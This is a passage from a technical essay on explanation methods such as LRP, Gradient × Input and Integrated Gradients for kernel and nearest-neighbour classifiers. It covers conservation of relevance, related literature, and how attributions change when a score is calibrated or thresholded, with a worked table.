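Distant root points remain a problem in the nearest-neighbour network. In the vote among six examples, the pair that determines $g$ at $(1,1)$ does not determine it at $(0,0)$, so attributions measured from zero add up to 8 although $g$ rises by only 5. Measuring from the pair's midpoint avoids this because the same pair still determines $g$ there.

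The developers of LRP do not seem to have published a direct reply to Sixt and Landgraf. Bley and colleagues, who include two of the creators of deep Taylor decomposition, use the theory without citing the critique. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) defends LRP on other grounds. It treats conservation of relevance as a main requirement, and uses the link with Gradient × Input to find layers where conservation fails and design better rules for them. This defence is of limited help here because $\mathcal E_\eta$ generally breaks conservation in the linear layer.

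*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) acknowledges that many methods break implementation invariance and studies canonization, which restructures a network into a standard form before explaining it. Merging duplicate support vectors is a small canonization step. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) evaluates LRP experimentally, comparing its attributions in language models with the words known to determine a verb's form. Such a test needs a task where the right attribution is known, and nobody has yet built one for these distance-based classifiers.

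### When the user acts on the original score

Some users need a probability as well as a class. A clinic might convert $f$ into a probability of disease by fitting an S-shaped curve to patients whose diagnosis is known, and then treat everyone above 80%. The probability rises with $f$, so at every input the two increase fastest in the same direction. An explanation of $g$ can point the wrong way, for example just beyond the support vector at $(2,0)$ in the three-point machine, where $f$ and the probability both fall while $g$ rises.

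If the user only needs to know why a case is above a cut-off, the rewriting still works. A cut-off on the probability corresponds to a level $t$ of the original score, which only changes the offset. At $(1.5,0.5)$, where $f$ is 0.453, Gradient × Input on the rewritten score depends on $t$ as follows:

| Cut-off $t$ | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.89 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 4.19 | −0.15 |
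| 0.3 | 2.98 | −0.29 |
| 0.453 | 2.59 | −0.33 |

In the last row, the input is on the new decision boundary, so the slopes are parallel to those of $f$. Using the explanation for $t=0$ when the real cut-off is 0.3 would give the second feature the wrong sign.

If the predicted number matters, for example in setting an insurance premium, the user should explain $f$ or the probability directly. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that attributions should then add up to the change in the score. Integrated Gradients satisfies this for both $f$ and the probability, and exact Shapley values satisfy it for $f$. The kernel's bumps now belong in the explanation, because the model does give a different probability to a patient unlike anyone in the training data.

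A user could also calibrate $g$ instead of $f$, so that the explanation and the probability come from the same score. This would change the probabilities, especially far from the data. In the one-feature machine at $x=3$, $f$ is 0.02, close to its value on the boundary, but $g$ is 12. Reading $g$ as log-odds would give a probability above 99.999% for an input two units from the nearest support vector.
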